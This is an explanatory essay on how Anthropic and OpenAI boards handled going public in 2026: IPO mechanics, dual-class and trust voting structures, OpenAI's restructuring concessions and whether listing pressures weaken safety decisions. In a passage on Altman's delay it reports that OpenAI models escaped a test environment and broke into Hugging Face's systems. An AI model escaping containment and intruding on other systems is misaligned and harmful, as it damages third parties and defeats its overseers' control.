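# Board oversight and safety disclosure when AI companies go public

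## How an AI company goes public and who decides

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The shares then trade on an exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Private investors had funded the specialist American developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day. In 2026 the boards of these companies had to decide whether to keep relying on private money. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on 19 November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, postponed its listing.

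Before any company goes public, its board must decide who will control it and what to tell investors about it. At an AI developer, these decisions affect more than money. Whoever controls the company decides whether to release a model that can break into computer networks. The prospectus, the disclosure document for investors, is also one of the few descriptions of such a model that the company's directors may have to defend in court.

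### Boards, executives and shareholders

A board of directors is the small group that shareholders elect to direct a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and oversees how the company handles risk. Executives do the daily work, which at an AI developer includes choosing what to train, running tests and proposing release dates. Shareholders own the company and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but they cannot order the executives to hold a model back. Shareholders who want that have to persuade the directors or replace them.

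The same people often hold several of these positions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Dario Amodei is its chief executive and a director, while Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. They are among the seven co-founders who together cast 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, but a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose.

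The directors first decide whether to list at all. Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026), a law firm's manual for clients, describes the benefits as a large sum of capital, a market in which early investors can sell, and shares that the company can use to pay staff or buy other firms. The drawbacks are compliance costs, a higher risk of lawsuits, disclosure of plans to competitors, and pressure to focus on the short-term share price.

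Anthropic needed a huge amount of capital, but not immediately. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand. On those figures, the directors could probably have waited a year to go public and still paid the computing bills, though they would have had to find the money for most of the rest.

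So the date was a choice, and competition can affect it. When Anthropic submitted its draft IPO filing in June, Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) cited analysts who thought that going first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two giant AI offerings at once. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) doubted that the order mattered much, since Wall Street already knew both Anthropic and OpenAI well. If the analysts are right, a board that delays an offering for safety reasons could lose investment to a competitor that doesn't delay.

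Directors also choose the share structure, which sets how many votes each class of share carries. A company can sell shares with one vote each to the public and give its founders a class with enough votes to outvote public shareholders. The exchanges allow this. They normally require a majority of independent directors, as the law firm Goodwin's *See What's Ahead* explains, but they exempt controlled companies, where a single holder can elect most directors, from some governance rules. Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules.

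Finally, the directors are responsible for the disclosure. A majority of them must sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. According to the law blog Securities Lawyer 101, federal law makes those responsible for the statement liable for material misstatements and omissions, meaning those substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision.

### From the first draft to the first trade

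A company starts preparing for a stock market listing long before the public hears of it. Gibson Dunn's model timeline allows six to twelve months for planning, during which the board approves the project, fills its empty seats and has the accounts audited to the standard for listed companies. The timeline allows another four to six weeks for drafting.

The company then sends a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026. Congress created this confidential route for companies with less than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue, and in 2017 the SEC's staff opened a version of it to all other companies. Anthropic had revenue of $4.58 billion in 2025, so it needed the wider version. A draft commits the company to very little, because nobody has to sign it and the company can withdraw. Anthropic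 wrote in its announcement that the draft "gives us the option to go public".

SEC staff read the draft and send comments. They can ask the company to explain, correct or add to a passage, and the company replies by letter and amends the text, sometimes over several rounds. The staff check the document against disclosure and accounting rules. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) states that they do not evaluate the merits of an offering or guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate. Nobody at this stage tests the company's models or asks whether it should be building them.

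In Gibson Dunn's timeline, the public filing comes eight to fourteen weeks after the confidential draft. Anthropic took 21 weeks and published its registration statement on 26 October. During that time, outsiders knew that a draft existed but could not read it.

Under the procedures in the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a company must publish its registration statement, along with the first confidential draft and every amendment to it, at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives and bankers present the offering to large investors. Anthropic's roadshow began on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing. Anyone who wanted to compare the prospectus with Anthropic's safety reports therefore had 15 days before the roadshow began and 23 days before the company set a price. The SEC's staff release their correspondence with a company no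 earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December at the earliest, a month after the public bought shares.

A company keeps revising its public filing until the sale. Anthropic left the price and number of shares blank in October and again in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November. In the second amendment, on 10 November, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The day before, bankers had received a version with about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, which the company then withdrew, according to a Reuters account in International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*.

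Once the SEC staff have no more comments, the company asks the SEC to declare the registration effective, and only then may it sell shares. At the same time, the company and its underwriters, the banks that buy the new shares and resell them to investors, set a single price based on orders from the roadshow. On 18 November, Anthropic and its underwriters set the price at $83 and enlarged the offering to 980 million shares. According to the company's release, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), Anthropic sold about 956 million of these and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that the seven co-founders each planned to sell roughly $260 million in shares. Two of them sit on the board, so they had a direct personal interest in the listing going ahead, although each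 founder kept a stake worth more than $18 billion.

The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic received about $79.4 billion. Business partners including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price, bringing the total to $107.3 billion. The underwriters have a 30-day option to buy 147 million more shares. If they buy them all, the public offering will total about $93.5 billion.

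Reports of what Anthropic was worth at $83 a share differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because people count different shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post about the second amendment to the filing, found 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, plus about 2.8 billion more that could go to holders of options and restricted stock. The outstanding shares, including the extra ones from the enlarged sale, were worth about $1.1 trillion. Adding the shares for options and restricted stock gives roughly $1.3 trillion, still less than the $1.5 trillion that most newspapers printed.

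Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. A new stock opens some time after the morning bell, once the exchange and the lead banks have collected buy and sell orders, sometimes for hours, and found a price at which the two sides balance. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. By midday the price had slipped to about $107. Any gain over the offering price belongs to the investors who bought at $83, and the company receives none of it.

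From then on, Anthropic must publish periodic reports on its finances, business and risks, and promptly disclose certain major events in between. A prospectus is a single document written to sell shares, but these reports continue for as long as the company stays listed, including in bad years. SEC staff review every reporting company at least once every three years.

### Capabilities that add value and liability at once

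An AI developer's filings differ from a retailer's or an oil company's because of what its product can do. A safety-relevant capability is something a model can do that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding software flaws, helping to make weapons, or acting outside its instructions. Developers describe these capabilities in system cards, which are published reports on a model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

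A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, for the people who will use or study the model. It publishes a prospectus when it offers shares, for the people who may buy them. The two releases can fall close together. Anthropic released two new variants of Claude, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, two weeks after it published its prospectus and one day before the roadshow. Investors who had relied on the October prospectus had therefore used a document that predated these models.

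A bank will pay for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and pay more for a better one, because it wants to find its own weaknesses before a thief does. But a thief could use the same skill to break into the bank's systems, and the model itself might break in if it acted outside its assigned task. No developer can sell such a model for defence without creating some risk of these attacks. Anthropic supplies Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, for cybersecurity and biomedical research, which reduces the number of possible misusers but also shrinks the market.

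Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that people could use AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported. It also cautioned that the damages from a catastrophic incident might exceed any insurance it could obtain, according to a Wall Street Journal report that International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* relayed.

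An uninsured loss falls on the company first, but the company can pay out no more than it owns, and shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Victims bear any harm beyond that, and it doesn't lower the share price further. Investors therefore have a reason to care about dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one than the public has. How much this difference matters depends on how likely the very largest accidents are, and people who otherwise agree in this area tend to disagree about that.

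### Where the developers stand

SpaceX became an AI company when it merged with xAI in February, four months before its listing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic was therefore the first AI laboratory on the stock market, as some reports claim, only if SpaceX is excluded as a rocket company. OpenAI has taken only the first formal step toward listing. According to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's October filing, OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds in September. The totals for both completed offerings come from HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

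| Company | Position on 19 November 2026 | Raised from the public | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Listed in June at $135 a share | $75 billion, or about $86 billion with the underwriters' option | $1.77 trillion at listing |
| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November at $83 a share | $81.3 billion before the underwriters' option | About $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares |
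| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft in June; observers expect a listing by early 2027 | Nothing yet | About $852 billion in a March funding round |

Three main camps disagree about what a board should do in this position. One holds that a developer should stay private until it can show that its systems are safe enough for it to answer to investors who will want growth every quarter. Another wants it to list now to raise money, but keep control with founders or trustees whom outside shareholders cannot remove. The third doesn't trust founders or trustees to restrain themselves, and wants ordinary shareholders or public authorities to check them.

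## The case for staying private until safety improves

The case for staying private rests largely on what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that *Fortune* published on 12 September 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Pressed on whether OpenAI might still list that year, he answered, "I would say not 2026." *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he first wanted to deal with what safety and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) would require, and with how the industry and governments could work together. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as adding that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

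In the July before the interview, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the week of the interview, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* reported that Altman said it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarised his argument that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that people can monitor and control the model.

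In late September he said, more briefly, that OpenAI wouldn't race to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The phrase leaves open who would judge whether OpenAI could do so, and by what test.

The board's part in the delay is unclear. Directors decide whether a company lists, but Altman announced the delay himself, and Berkowitz and Phifer mention no vote. According to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI leans toward waiting until next year for IPO, NYT reports*, OpenAI's advisers presented the options to executives in June, and Altman answered. The directors may have debated the question, or the executives may not have brought them a proposal. OpenAI could put off its listing without a board vote because a company stays private unless it acts to list.

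### How a listing could make it harder to stop

The argument starts with quarterly reporting. Every quarter, a listed company publishes its results and analysts compare them with their forecasts. If the company holds back a model that investors had counted on, the missing revenue shows up in the next report or the one after. The share price may then fall, reducing the value of the shares that staff hold as part of their pay. A private company has to explain the same delay, but to fewer people and less often.

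Executives who expect a bad quarter can improve it by releasing a model early or cutting its tests short. The revenue shows up in the accounts right away, while accidents prevented by longer testing are never recorded there. If this argument is right, a listed developer would tend to release too soon even if nobody on its board wanted to take risks.

Lawsuits could add to the pressure. If the share price drops after a company pauses a model, shareholders may sue, claiming that executives hid the problem that made the pause necessary. Defending such a case is expensive even for a company that did nothing wrong. But the same threat gives executives a reason to disclose a problem early, before anyone can accuse them of hiding it. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because fear of litigation could make a developer more cautious or merely more secretive.

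Altman wants private status mainly for the freedom to pause. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development altogether. OpenAI had already paused training runs that summer to strengthen its safeguards.

He had given his staff a related reason in June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO*, he wrote that the faster recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) seemed likely to go, the more advantageous it could be to delay a listing. He added in the same message that AI might upend the world unpredictably and that OpenAI might be better off private while it did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. These remarks don't separate safety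 from profit, because an owner who expects a company's value to leap would also rather sell shares afterward.

Private investors also want growth, which weakens the contrast with a listed company. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, and Marketplace found that it has raised money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. Hedge funds, university endowments and pension funds also back large private companies, so many of the investors are the same ones who would buy the shares after a listing. Investors also react to delays. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company whose investment in OpenAI was due to reach about $65 billion by October, fell 13% in a day in June on news that the listing might slip, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*.

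OpenAI also needs more money from investors. *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster NTV, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI was on course to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast in February. By early December, OpenAI had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who buy in at that valuation will make a good return only if the company's value rises well above it.

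A company halfway through a funding round depends on investors who haven't paid yet, but a listed company keeps the proceeds of its share sale even if the price later collapses. Anthropic, with about $79 billion from its offering, might therefore find it easier in one respect than OpenAI to pause.

OpenAI, however, already has money to draw on. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told staff in August that the $122 billion it raised in March "gives us flexibility", Financial Express reported. If all of that arrived in cash, it would last more than two and a half years at the 2026 rate, so OpenAI could probably afford to turn down an investor who objected to a pause. Staying private seems to affect how often and how publicly a developer has to account for itself much more than it affects what investors want.

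Less reporting also means the public learns less. Kantrowitz (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI, The ‘Bailout,’ and The Likely Path Forward* that without quarterly filings, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's finances from whatever its executives said. A year later, outsiders still relied on leaks for much of what they knew about its revenue. OpenAI has drafted a prospectus, which should contain its own account of the dangers, but the draft is still confidential.

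Sceptics also can't easily short a private company, meaning bet that its share price will fall. Altman said in 2025 that he would love to tell his critics to short the stock. Outside scrutiny is one of the few things likely to correct a board that is fooling itself about how safe a model is, and a developer that stays private for safety's sake gives up some of that scrutiny.

### OpenAI's structure and the attorneys general

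Altman also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" in the September interview. He said the company had put up with it for a long time because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to LAist. Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*.

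The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to in return for concessions, which the two states set out in separate documents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, and requires OpenAI to use charitable assets for their intended purpose and to keep operating in California.

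The most important concession, according to Not For Private Gain, is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they make decisions about safety or security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, which makes this rule stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation.

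The foundation can also intervene on safety through the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release. The committee's independence matters because members who also run the business might hesitate to use that power. To address this, Delaware required the foundation's board to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this requirement, whose deadline fell in late October 2026.

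The term allows all but two of the foundation's directors to sit on both boards. If they did, most of the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors would be company directors themselves. LAist reported that OpenAI didn't respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the foundation independent.

If OpenAI went public by selling new shares, the foundation's stake would shrink. For example, if the new shares made up a tenth of the company afterwards, a 26% stake would fall to about 23%. But a smaller stake wouldn't by itself remove the foundation's exclusive right to choose directors. The rule on safety decisions and the committee's power also don't appear to depend on OpenAI staying private. The Delaware attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes, and a listing could well involve some. This requirement gives her time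 to object but not the power to veto the changes.

The main protections would probably carry over, unless OpenAI negotiated changes or rewrote its charter. Investors won't be able to check until OpenAI publishes its prospectus. The relevant details are the charter that would apply after the share sale and the vote needed to amend it.

If the protections do carry over, the case for staying private is weaker. Directors of a listed OpenAI would still have to disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding whether a model was safe to release. A listing would add informal pressure from a falling share price, staff whose savings are in the stock, and analysts on quarterly calls. The more such incentives influence a board's decisions, relative to its formal powers, the more worrying a listing is. But if incentives usually outweigh formal powers, there is also reason to doubt that the foundation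 can restrain a private OpenAI that needs tens of billions of dollars a year.

In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, called the outcome inherently contrary to the company's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on its first plan.

### Whether money explains the delay

Altman's safety explanation came late in a long argument about money. At the end of 2025, Friar had said that OpenAI wasn't pursuing a listing. In 2026 Altman reportedly pushed for one in the fourth quarter, while Friar told colleagues that the company might not be ready because she was worried about $600 billion in future infrastructure commitments, against annualised revenue of $25 billion. This account comes from a company blog post, remio's *OpenAI's CEO Wants to Go Public This Year*, and deserves some caution. Reuters partly supported it in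 June, reporting that Friar had told associates to expect a listing in 2027. Both accounts describe her concerns about finances or timing, and neither describes a dispute over safety.

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. It wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that the listing might take a while because it wanted to do some things that were "likely easier as a private company", which it didn't name. Altman told staff that month to expect a listing within a year. He gave a reason to delay, but also said that OpenAI's need for computing power might force it to raise money sooner.

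Later in June the *New York Times* reported a more concrete obstacle. OpenAI's advisers had said the company could wait until 2027 to list at a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower one, and Altman refused to go below $1 trillion. The advisers were nervous about volatile technology markets and about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen from a high of $202 to $153 within weeks of its debut, The Decoder reported. The shares were still above their $135 offering price. ChatGPT's user numbers had also stalled at around 900 million, short of the billion OpenAI had expected.

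By August OpenAI had more or less settled on going public in 2027. Friar told staff that it "will be a public company" that year, or earlier if the business continued to "inflect", which in finance usually means that growth picks up sharply. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, noted that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. Friar's condition for listing sooner was commercial, even though the break-in at Hugging Face had happened a month earlier.

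OpenAI already planned to list in 2027 when Altman cited safety in September. He gave up the chance of going public in the remaining three and a half months of 2026. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) notes that his statement was the first on-the-record confirmation that the listing wouldn't happen that year. People who had followed the earlier reports, however, would have learned little about the date from it.

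His reason may still have been sincere. A company can have two good reasons to wait, and he had told staff in June that rapid progress in AI might justify a delay. He may also have given up investment by waiting, since some of the $81.3 billion that investors spent on Anthropic's shares in November might have gone to OpenAI if it had been ready first. But OpenAI had weaker revenue (about $10 billion in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $17 billion), and investors might have received it poorly.

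I don't think outsiders can tell how much each reason contributed to the delay, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when caution is expensive. A better test would be whether OpenAI still chose to wait when it could get its trillion-dollar price with its safety problems unsolved.

### Preparing for 2027

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 4 November that the company would likely be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027*. In a memo to staff on 3 December, he treated the listing as settled.

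Bloomberg obtained the memo and reported it the next day. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman told staff to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to money that arrives later, and to stop chasing substitutes such as weekly users. He also told them to plan around six months rather than two years. One reason he gave was the listing, which would bring "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same day that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target.

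The memo complicates the case for staying private, because pressure from public investors had already reached OpenAI's staff while the company was still private. The measure Brockman chose, time-discounted revenue, also bears on safety. If a model is ready to sell but needs another three months of testing, that revenue falls with each month of waiting, so a manager who follows the measure will see the extra testing as a loss.

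Brockman did set limits, writing that staff should accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission", in a passage that CNBC saw and Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quoted. He said OpenAI would "thread safety and security through everything we do" and keep some long-term bets, such as using AI to develop drugs. These are sensible instructions, but they're much harder to measure than revenue, and people tend to focus on the numbers their bosses judge them by.

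The case for staying private depends heavily on how long a developer plans to do so. A developer with no plans to list can largely ignore how public investors would judge its next two quarters, but one that expects to list within about a year has to produce figures that will attract them. Until it lists, it also doesn't have to publish the reports required of a listed company. For a while, that combination could be worse for safety than either listing or staying private for a long time.

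On 3 December, Friar said OpenAI would hold back any model it judged too capable and not ready for release, according to *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The company had to be able to make that promise in person to customers, regulators and governments. The promise would be hardest to keep when quarterly revenue was already short. Under the October 2025 terms, though, the Safety and Security Committee could stop a release over the executives' objections, and the directors couldn't count the lost revenue as a reason to go ahead.

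## The case for listing while founders and a trust keep control

Anthropic went public before the safety problems that Altman cited were solved. Its founders don't dispute that investors can push a developer toward unsafe choices. To prevent this, they sold shares to the public that carry a claim on the profits but too few votes to apply that pressure.

The seven co-founders made this case to investors in the prospectus. They wrote that they wanted to help humanity come safely through a technological upheaval and that every shareholder would be taking part in the attempt, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reported that they asked future shareholders not to think of the purchase as just another investment, and that they described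 devotion to the mission as a commercial advantage because it attracts talented staff.

They also warned that the mission might cost shareholders money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quoted a warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic might delay or abandon business opportunities for its public purpose. An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings would find it hard to claim later that a pause came as a surprise.

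### Paying to stay at the frontier

The argument starts from the claim that a developer that falls behind can't study the most dangerous models first-hand and has less influence over competitors and governments. After the AI companies signed a safety accord with the White House in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes the remark. Anthropic made a similar claim in its prospectus, calling frontier capability and safety "mutually reinforcing".

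The case for listing depends heavily on the premise that most useful safety work requires models close to the best available. If researchers could do most of that work on models a year behind the best, Anthropic could spend far less and wouldn't need public money for safety's sake. The premise also applies to every competitor, so a rival that accepts it will speed up when Anthropic does, and Anthropic will then have to raise more money to keep up.

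Keeping pace with competitors is already expensive. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, it has about $450 billion in cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. It has promised to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the machines.

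These contracts could influence a safety decision much as shareholders might. If Anthropic held a model back for six months, it would lose revenue while still having to pay for cloud services, and no share structure would change what it owes. But the listing eased this pressure for a while. Anthropic raised about $105 billion before fees from the public offering and the private sale to its business partners, well above the $70.7 billion due under its purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027. Over the full life of the contracts, it will still need revenue from new models or money from more investors.

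### What each class of share can do

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Classes A and N carry a claim on its profits. Anthropic describes the classes on the cover of its registration statement and calls the arrangement novel. In the table, "general matters" means questions that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of some directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
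| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no other vote | No |
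| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors through Class T, and the holders of Class F and Class A elect the other three. Because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, the founders can fill all three seats whenever they agree, and public shareholders can't outvote them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that Anthropic warned Class A buyers they couldn't swing an election "regardless of how they vote".

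Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reported that each founder would keep about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the sale. That is roughly 240 million shares, so a pension fund with 5% of the class would own around 375 million and would have paid more than $30 billion for them at the offering price.

The Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote. The fund holds 5% of those shares, so it has about 2.5% of the vote if every holder votes. It has no say over the trust's four seats. Even if every other Class A holder joined the fund against the founders' Class F share, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

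The founders' voting majority is larger because together they also own about 22% of the Class A shares. If they vote those shares the same way as the Class F share, they cast about 61% of the general vote (50.1% plus 22% of 49.9%). Astera gives a combined figure of 51.1%, which doesn't match its own count of their shares.

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's suppliers from gaining votes as they invest. The seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of stock privately, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, all received Class N shares. If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, which carries one vote per share. The conversion spreads the other 49.9% of the vote over more shares and leaves the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

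### How the founders vote and when their power ends

The first version of Anthropic's filing did not include the founders' Class F shares, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter that compared the seven versions Anthropic has published. Under that first version, the trust would still have chosen most of the board, but ordinary shareholders could have outvoted the founders on everything else. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that the founders' own stake would have given them only a limited say after the IPO.

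Without Class F, an activist fund could have campaigned for the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, or won a shareholder vote calling for faster releases. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a public bid for shareholders' stock) or the removal of directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company also warned that the founders and the trust might have different interests from other shareholders.

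Dario Amodei and the six other founders jointly control the Class F share through Founder LLC. Each has one vote, and a majority normally decides, so any four can direct the share. Four founders who together hold about 13% of the Class A shares can therefore outvote everyone else. Some decisions need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member of Founder LLC and has no vote in it.

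If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Because there are seven founders, a deadlock would require an abstention or a departure. If one founder had left, the other six were split three to three, and 70% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would also favour it and it would pass. The pension fund's 5% would then count as 5% of the general vote instead of 2.5%. A serious quarrel among the founders could therefore give Class A shareholders the control over general matters that the founders meant to keep for themselves.

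Class F has no fixed expiry date. Libnanews reports that it starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three qualifying founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it after another 450 days, or about a year and a half in all. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Until then, the founders keep the same 50.1% even as their number shrinks, and if only three remained, two of them could normally direct it.

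After Class F ends, Class A holders would decide general matters and elect three directors, while the trust would still choose the other four. The board would be divided into three similar-sized groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Outsiders could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Staggered terms would matter most if the trust had lost its share too, because a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to win a majority. Anthropic has planned for that loss, and its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public purpose.

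### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

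The trust now elects four of the seven directors. If one of those four sides with the three directors the trust doesn't elect, the remaining trust-elected directors lose the vote. thezvi also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others, so the trust's majority may be less secure than it appears.

According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which almost entirely reflect how much stock they have pledged to charity and which expire when Class F does. How well the trust could resist depends on how large a vote an override needs and whether staff would side with executives against the trustees.

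OpenAI's history suggests that people with a financial stake in a company might force its board to reverse a decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, under pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and its own staff, who held valuable equity. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

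Both described a company without Class F or Class E. Since the listing, founders and staff who rejected a trustee decision would have formal votes to use against it, whereas OpenAI's employees could only apply pressure. An override could be useful if the trustees chose badly or somebody captured the trust. But it also weakens the trust when the trustees disagree with the people running the company, which is the situation Anthropic created it for.

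### Who could replace Amodei, stop a release or reverse a delay

The trust can't dismiss Amodei itself, because the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust couldn't dismiss him even after choosing most of the board. But it can elect directors who would dismiss him. If the board decides by simple majority, the trust's four directors could replace him over the objections of the other three. If those four refused, the trust could remove them and elect others.

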